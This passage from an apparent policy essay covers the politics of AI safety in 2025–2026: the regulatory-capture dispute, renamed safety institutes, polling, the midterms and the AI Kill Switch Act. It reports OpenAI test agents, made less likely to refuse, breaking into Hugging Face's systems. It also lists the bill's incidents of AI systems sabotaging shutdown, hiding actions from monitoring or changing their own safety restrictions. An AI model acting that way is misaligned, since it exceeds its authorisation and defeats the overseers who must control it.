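| Impact, immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
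| Likelihood, immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If the headlines had distracted people, ratings of immediate risks would have fallen. Only the impact rating in the second experiment fell, and the drop just missed statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce it. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

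These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and the experiments took place two years before the incidents of 2026. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to official agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. The AI Now Institute's complaint was mainly about policy fights, so the experiments do not refute it.

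### Are safety warnings a bid for regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape rules for their own benefit, for instance to keep out smaller rivals. The argument for suspecting it in AI safety depends on fixed costs. If a safety law required every developer to spend $5 million a year on tests and paperwork, that would be 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but less than 0.1% for one that earns $7 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate in October 2025. The larger company could therefore gain from a burdensome law, and it could win support for one by frightening the public.

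Sacks responded to Clark's essay in October 2025 by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and calling it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" because he thought Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

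Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had supported a California law, SB 53, only because Congress was too slow. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, and it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from that duty. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

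The dispute resumed in August 2026, when Sacks repeated his charge on a podcast. Amodei answered that Anthropic had tried to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. He thought AI concentrated economic power mainly because computing is expensive.

Sacks's claim about a "state regulatory frenzy" is the easiest to check, and the evidence counts against it. Idaho and Illinois passed AI laws in 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded, and most later state laws placed no specific duties on AI developers. SB 53 also exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties, although any company that trains a frontier model must still publish some information about it and report serious safety incidents.

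Anthropic's positions on SB 53 and SB 1047 are harder to interpret. Its endorsement of SB 53 said that the law "would formalize practices" that it and other leading laboratories already followed. Supporting the law therefore required little change from Anthropic, so a sincere company and a calculating one would both have had reason to do it. SB 1047 was stricter, which makes Anthropic's response to it better evidence of its motives. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. A company that wanted to burden its rivals with regulation would probably have been more enthusiastic. But Anthropic's hesitation fits the AI Now Institute's version of capture, in which companies persuade governments to adopt rules too weak to constrain anyone.

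Clark and Amodei wrote about the boat in 2016, when OpenAI was a non-profit with little to sell, so they did not invent their worries to protect Anthropic's revenue. Bengio, a university scientist, gives similar warnings. Regulatory capture is still possible, because sincere people can also support rules that benefit them. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle and the bootleggers who profited from them.

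Internal documents would help most in judging Sacks's accusation, especially any in which staff discussed a rule's effect on competitors. Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would also help. A law that held developers responsible for everything users did with a downloaded model could end open releases, even if it exempted small companies. Amodei says he wants rules that allow open-weight models while addressing their risks. If Anthropic backed strict limits on them without good evidence of danger, the accusation would become much more plausible.

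### The renamed safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and both removed the word "safety" from their institute's name in 2025.

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This narrowed its remit, which had included bias and misinformation when Rishi Sunak's government launched it in 2023.

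Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. They seem to have been right about the most extreme risks. Ten days later, in a statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle told Parliament that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the institute would be critical to studying it. "Security" therefore still included loss of control, but bias was dropped. This is some institutional evidence for the critics who fear distraction, although the priorities ministers gave were crime and defence, not extinction.

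In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security. The centre stayed within NIST and kept testing models under voluntary agreements. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign models for hidden weaknesses and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Its list of duties did not mention loss of control over AI.

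Observers disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) described the same core mission continuing under a new name. The centre's testing supports MacKenzie's view. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, and all five major American laboratories had agreed to give it early access to models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

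The centre lost influence, but mostly later. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the British institute had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. By November, officials had asked the American centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). By then the centre also had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

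### The orders on "woke AI" and "super intelligence"

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. In it, he cited chatbots that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, and he called "diversity, equity, and inclusion" a destructive ideology. Under the order, agencies may buy a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, only if it meets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means the model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers, unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

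The order applies only to federal purchases, and Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Officials may let companies comply by disclosing their instructions to the model or their test results, and may make exceptions for national security. But a supplier that breaks the terms and does not correct the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. Because companies usually sell similar models to everybody, a purchasing rule could affect private users too.

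The order's only named example of ideological dogma comes from the left, although its two principles sound neutral. Biden's order had treated discrimination by AI as a safety problem, whereas Trump's treats some attempts to prevent it as a problem. Officials of the two administrations could therefore disagree about whether the same adjustment improved a model.

Trump changed the vocabulary again on 29 September 2026 with *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Agencies do not have to alter existing regulations,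 contracts or grants, and the order cannot change the wording of laws.

Trump had complained that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Hindustan Times interpreted the change of name as an attempt to improve AI's poor public image. The order imposes no duty on developers, but some organisations have adopted the new term. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November, and Elon Musk promised to rename SpaceXAI, as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

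Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a system that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. The order instead gives "super intelligence" the legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including software that recommends films. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects more advanced capabilities.

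The overlap could confuse legislation. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the development of superintelligence, with penalties like those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. They mean systems that might escape human control, but as federal agencies must now use the term, a ban on super intelligence would also cover chatbots on government websites.

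## What the public thinks and how far it divides by party

AI was already unpopular when Trump renamed it in September 2026. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll the following month, 57% of Americans called it bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. People who dislike AI may not want the government to regulate it, and those who want regulation may not change their vote to get it. Polls give good evidence that Americans want AI regulated, reasonable evidence about how far the parties' voters differ, and poor evidence about whether the issue changes how people vote.

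### How many people want regulation

In June and July 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% answered "too little", 22% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". In February and March, 65% had answered "too little", and the increase was small enough to be chance. The researchers interviewed 1,241 people both times, so they could check whether individuals had changed their minds. Even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% thought in the earlier round that the government had done too little, according to the centre's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

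An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

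Few people want to stop AI altogether. In a September survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most wanted to slow its development, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Those views are compatible if China slows down too. If it doesn't, a senator who wants a slowdown and a president who wants to win the race can both cite the survey as support.

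Americans also disagree about who should regulate AI. When Fox News asked registered voters in December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. Many people want more regulation but doubt that the government can do it well. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 67% of adults had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly.

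### Wording and sponsors

Poll results on AI regulation can change when pollsters mention a drawback. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first, and 80% chose protection. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a harder choice, in which stricter rules might mean losing the lead to China. A majority still preferred the stricter rules, but Republicans were clearly less willing than Democrats to accept them.

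Campaign groups commission many of the polls that politicians quote. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter, found that nearly three-quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two-thirds supported pausing development immediately until developers had proved the technology safe. A conditional pause is easier to accept than a complete stop, which may explain the apparent conflict with the CBS survey.

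The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that campaigns for regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters for a report in June 2026. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported a guaranteed "off" switch, and 72% in both parties supported compulsory safety tests before release. When the institute asked about a government "formal review process" for the most advanced models, support was 76% among Democrats and 64% among Republicans, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* The party gap was wider when the safeguard included a role for government, as it had been among state legislators in 2021.

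Polls sponsored by groups on opposite sides of the debate over state AI laws have both found majorities for the sponsor's position. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, polled 2,257 likely voters in late 2025. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to resist Republican efforts to stop states regulating AI. A few months earlier, TechNet, an industry group, commissioned a poll of more than 1,000 registered voters. RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that most of them preferred a national framework to a state-led one.

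The two results are consistent, because a voter may want the federal government to lead and still object to stopping the states from acting while Congress does nothing. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked who should lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure. With a third of the public undecided, small changes in a question's wording can easily produce a majority.

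The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has respondents read a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against each proposal before they answer, and experts from both sides check the text. RCR Wireless reported that in the program's summer 2025 survey of 1,202 adults, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported government certification of AI systems. Between 59% and 69% of respondents agreed with arguments against stifling innovation, and between 77% and 84% agreed with arguments for preventing harm in advance.

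The University of Maryland also found almost no party gap on a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats in favour. State legislators were much further apart on such weapons in 2021. The questions differed, but the briefing may also help explain the smaller gap, since it gave respondents something to rely on besides their party.

The Maryland programme repeated its AI questions in 2026 with 2,509 adults nationally and 19,564 in competitive states and districts, according to Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). The party gaps were again small. But Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the researchers chose the questions for their earlier bipartisan support. The results are good evidence that agreement on those proposals has lasted, but they exaggerate how much the parties' voters agree about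 AI policy as a whole.

### The gap between the parties' voters

Since 2021, Pew has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. That year 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned, including independents who leaned towards each party. The figures converged in 2025. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults and found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The gap is half as wide as in 2021, and Democrats are now the more concerned group.

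Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that concern about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats between 2023 and 2026 and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It hardly changed among moderates in both parties. The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the share of Republicans barely changed, going from 70% to 68%.

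On other questions the gap ranges from nothing to 65 points.

| View | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models need safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, in Cawley | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 56% | 49% | 7 |
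| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| AI brings a high risk of greater inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 66% | 36% | 30 |
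| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |

Voters of both parties tend to support specific AI safeguards. They differ more about inequality, on which the parties already had positions, and most when a question names Harris and Trump. Even so, the 65-point gap over the two candidates on AI was the smallest of the eight policy areas that Annenberg tested, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

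As with trust in the government to regulate AI, answers to Annenberg's question about "too little" regulation probably depend partly on which party holds the presidency. The 22-point gap may therefore overstate the disagreement about regulation itself.

Some political scientists think party has very little effect on views of AI regulation. In their 2025 poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, but party had no significant effect once they controlled for age, education, ideology and other characteristics, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. However, Democrats and Republicans differ in ideology more than in almost anything else, so controlling for it removes much of the difference that an election campaign would bring out.

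Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez grouped people by their beliefs about how AI affects the economy and found a large group who thought it would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. This group preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, and these beliefs already aligned with party preferences. A politician could therefore connect these beliefs to a party without having to persuade such voters of anything new.

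### Support in seven countries

American surveys cannot show whether these patterns depend on American parties. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. They first asked how strongly people agreed that AI "requires regulation". Agreement was strong in every country, highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest in India and South Africa.

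Lundgren and Tallberg then ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in their aim (innovation or safety), regulator (government or the companies themselves) and level (national or international). The researchers estimated how much each feature mattered from how often people chose proposals that had it.

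Safety mattered most to people, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation (roughly 56% against 44%). The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Safety came first in all seven countries, although the Chinese result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The countries differed more on the other features. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government to company control, while Brazilians slightly preferred company control. Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules. Americans had no clear preference on average, which may be because they divide by party. In the May Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

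Support for regulation was higher among people who considered AI very risky or knew more about it, and it rose with age, education and income. Left-right ideology and trust in government made no significant difference. Occupation didn't either, even though some jobs are more exposed to AI than others. In the choice experiment, people who found AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly. Highly educated, high-income respondents in professional or managerial jobs favoured it less strongly, which may matter because legislators usually belong to that group.

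The finding on ideology is an average across seven countries, so it could hide a division in one of them. "Left" and "right" also mean different things in India and the United States, and describing oneself as left-wing is not the same as being loyal to a party. An older German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), reached a different result. It analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023 and classified them by how they intended to vote. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment, as well as on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. The results may differ because the German study measured voting intention rather than ideology.

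### Do party cues change opinions about AI?

Elite cues seem to have caused the changes in Pew's figures, but surveys taken at different times cannot prove it. Liberal Democrats may have become more worried because Trump embraced AI, or because they read more about job losses. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, note that the influence of party cues varies widely across contexts, so results on taxes or immigration are a poor guide to AI. Researchers could test this directly by showing everybody the same AI bill, telling randomly chosen people that Trump or a leading Democrat supports it, and comparing the answers.

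In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Jungherr and colleagues told some people that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively and others that Republican candidates had, then asked about AI regulation. This tests how people react to bad behaviour by their own side or the other, which is close to, but different from, testing how they react to hearing where their party stands on a law. The data also provide a baseline from before AI had clear party sides. Among 1,477 respondents who liked the Republican Party much better than the Democrats, 41% agreed that developers should immediately stop building, training and using powerful AI.

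*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports another experiment, on trust in chatbots, in which 2,144 people discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Warning some of them beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. Republicans who received no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, but the difference was too small to detect among those who were warned. A partisan message can therefore change how both Democrats and Republicans respond to an AI system, but this is not evidence about their views on regulation.

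In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that campaigns against blocking state AI laws, published a survey comparing statements by well-known people. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with the AI investor Marc Andreessen. Because the three men made different statements, the results cannot show how much voters were responding to the speaker and how much to the argument.

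The reputations of AI companies give a hint of how cues may affect opinion outside an experiment. In a yearly poll by Axios and Harris, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, after the White House had changed hands. Axios (2026) reported similar, widening gaps for Meta, Nvidia and X. But Anthropic, which had openly quarrelled with the Trump administration, had a gap of only one point, although Republicans should have rated it lower if they simply followed the president.

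### Did AI change votes in November 2026?

The best evidence on votes comes from the Voter Poll, which the research firm SSRS ran for the Associated Press and six broadcasters. SSRS planned about 75,000 interviews by phone and online from late October, and about 25,000 more at polling places in 15 states, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*.

Results reported by CNN and NBC show that 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The "crucial" group backed Democrats over Republicans by 66% to 31%. To find how much this group added to the Democrats' national lead, multiply its share of the electorate by its margin:

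0.23 × (66 − 31) = 0.23 × 35 ≈ 8 percentage points

KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups* (2026) reports that women backed Democrats by 19 points and men by two, which implies a national lead of ten or eleven points. Eight points is a large share of that lead, but that alone does not show that AI won the election for the Democrats.

But the sum only describes how these people voted. It would still give eight points if they had all chosen a party years ago and AI had persuaded none of them. Measuring AI's effect would require knowing how they would have voted if nobody had campaigned on it. If the issue persuaded one in twenty of them to switch from the Republicans to the Democrats, the national margin would change by 0.23 × 0.05 × 2, or about 2.3 points, because each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other.

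Partisans tend to name issues that suit their side. CBS News (2026) found that the cost of living was more crucial to people who voted Democratic and immigration enforcement to people who voted Republican, although supporters of both parties pay the same prices. Because a Republican president was promoting AI, Democrats had a reason to call it crucial even if it had not influenced their vote. Voters could also call several issues crucial, and roughly nine in ten said that government corruption was at least a major factor. Repeating the same calculation for every issue would count many voters several times, and the results could add up to more than the Democrats' whole lead.

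Age is another complication, because voters under 30 backed Democrats by 48 points, according to KJZZ, and people of that age are also more likely than older Americans to think AI is bad for society. Many of them would have voted Democratic for other reasons. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which people who opposed local data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. That makes some effect on voting more plausible. But the survey measured both opinions at the same time, so some respondents may have picked a candidate first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

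Few voters seem to have put AI first. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives CNN's early figures for the most important issue: the economy 39%, democracy 32%, immigration 14%, health care 8%, foreign policy 4% and crime 3%. These add up to 100%, so AI was probably not on the list. In a Marquette University poll before the election, Wisconsin voters ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal.

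Neither party had established itself as the more trusted on AI by the election. In the Voter Poll, 43% of voters trusted neither party on AI, close to the four in ten adults who said the same in the AP-NORC survey. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Those figures leave only 3% for any other answer, so they don't show the widespread distrust that appears when people can choose "neither". Only about half of each party's supporters told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to deal with AI.

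The Voter Poll also covered both AI and data centres in one question, so people worried about their jobs, human extinction or rising electricity bills could all answer "crucial". The Free Press Journal reported the combined 56% as a figure for "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, presented its two components, 23% and 33%, as figures for data centres alone.

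Opinions about AI and data centres are connected, but they do not always move together. Most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed data centres in their communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two rounds of interviews in 2026, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. A pollster could separate the two opinions by asking half the voters about AI and the other half about data centres.

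## How incidents and company warnings put safety on the national agenda

American opinion on whether the government should do more to regulate AI hardly changed in the first half of 2026, but attention in Washington changed much faster that summer. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. By mid-September, the president, the vice-president and the Speaker of the House were publicly responding to calls to slow AI down.

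### Why some accidents change policy

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, that pushes an issue up the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, included events that do little damage but suggest that worse could follow. He found that such events mattered most where organised groups were ready to use them. One reason, according to John Kingdon, another political scientist, is that attention fades quickly after an accident, so officials seldom have time to design a remedy and tend to pick up one that already exists. That gives an advantage to people who already have a proposal and are waiting for a problem to attach it to.

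In 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. Congress had argued since the 1970s about who should pay for such spills, so it had old bills to work from and passed a law the following year. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was more ambiguous. It caused no immediate deaths. Critics called it a near-disaster, but defenders of nuclear power could argue that the safety systems had worked.

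### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, detected an intruder in part of its systems in July 2026. On 16 July, it announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from beginning to end. The intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several login credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

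Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. The public had therefore heard about the attack from the victim before learning who was responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks for the test. Altman called the episode "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). When executives at other AI companies demanded details, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, according to Fortune (2026).

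Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so people could disagree about what the event meant, as they could after Three Mile Island. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that a model had gone "rogue". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that somebody had directed a system to do something and it had done it (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thought the attack proved his company's long-held belief that safety depends on openness and on giving every defender access to AI.

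### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, a bill that would let the government order companies to shut down dangerous AI systems. They had begun work on it before the incident became public, since a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's first public statement. Moran had introduced a separate bill on reporting AI incidents in June, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The AI Policy Institute had already polled voters on a guaranteed "off" switch, and the sponsors could cite its finding that 86% supported one.

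The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from responding and shut it down completely. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of one. Outside structured testing, any of these would count:

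- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to respond in proportion to the danger, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. That could mean suspending some accounts or shutting down the whole system. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials would have no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

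A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Most violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that earned the minimum $500 million from its system would lose a year's revenue from it in 25 days. For a company that earns $7 billion a year, the largest fine would only slightly exceed its daily revenue of about $19 million. For a larger company, the fine alone might not be a strong reason to obey.

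### Would it have covered the break-in?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presented the bill as a response to the recent break-in and to the Commerce Department's recent decision to use an export law against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking ability.

The bill may not cover the break-in or the Anthropic models. The break-in began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The government could argue that agents that had entered another company's servers were no longer in the test, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", but a court might disagree. For the Anthropic models, the secretary could issue an emergency order only after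 a covered incident, and being good at hacking does not count as one.

The Reason article reported concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single event. The date on the draft suggests otherwise, and helps explain why the bill fits the event so poorly. Thierer's other objections are stronger. He doubted that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and he thought companies might meet the government's minimum standard instead of competing to be safer. The bill would not solve the speed problem, because an order requires a finding by one cabinet secretary and consultation with two other officials. But companies would have to build shutdown mechanisms in advance, and could use them without waiting for an order.

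Some critics may also fear the government's power over AI models, since a foreign hospital or bank might hesitate to depend on software that Washington can turn off. Politico cited a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter foreign talk of a "kill switch" on American technology after the White House restricted new models.

The bill's supporters expected it to help business. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, a campaign group, argued that developers who can stop their agents will be able to sell them for riskier work, just as brakes allow cars to go fast. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the bill but thought the risk of extinction would require further measures.

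### Coxon's resignation

The next event to attract national attention came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

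Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He argued that Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed somebody less careful would build superintelligence if they did not build it first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not take on everybody's behalf. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as saying that "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" had made it more viable for American laboratories to agree to slow down. He was less hopeful about a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also asked researchers at the laboratories whether they were prepared to start advanced training runs without fully understanding the resulting systems.

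Coxon's central claim was that executives and senior researchers who chose measured words for the press admitted in private that they were afraid. Their fear does not prove that the danger is real, and outsiders cannot easily check private conversations. But Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. It is also harder to suspect an employee of seeking regulatory capture when he gives up his job to criticise the company.

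### Amodei asks for slower development

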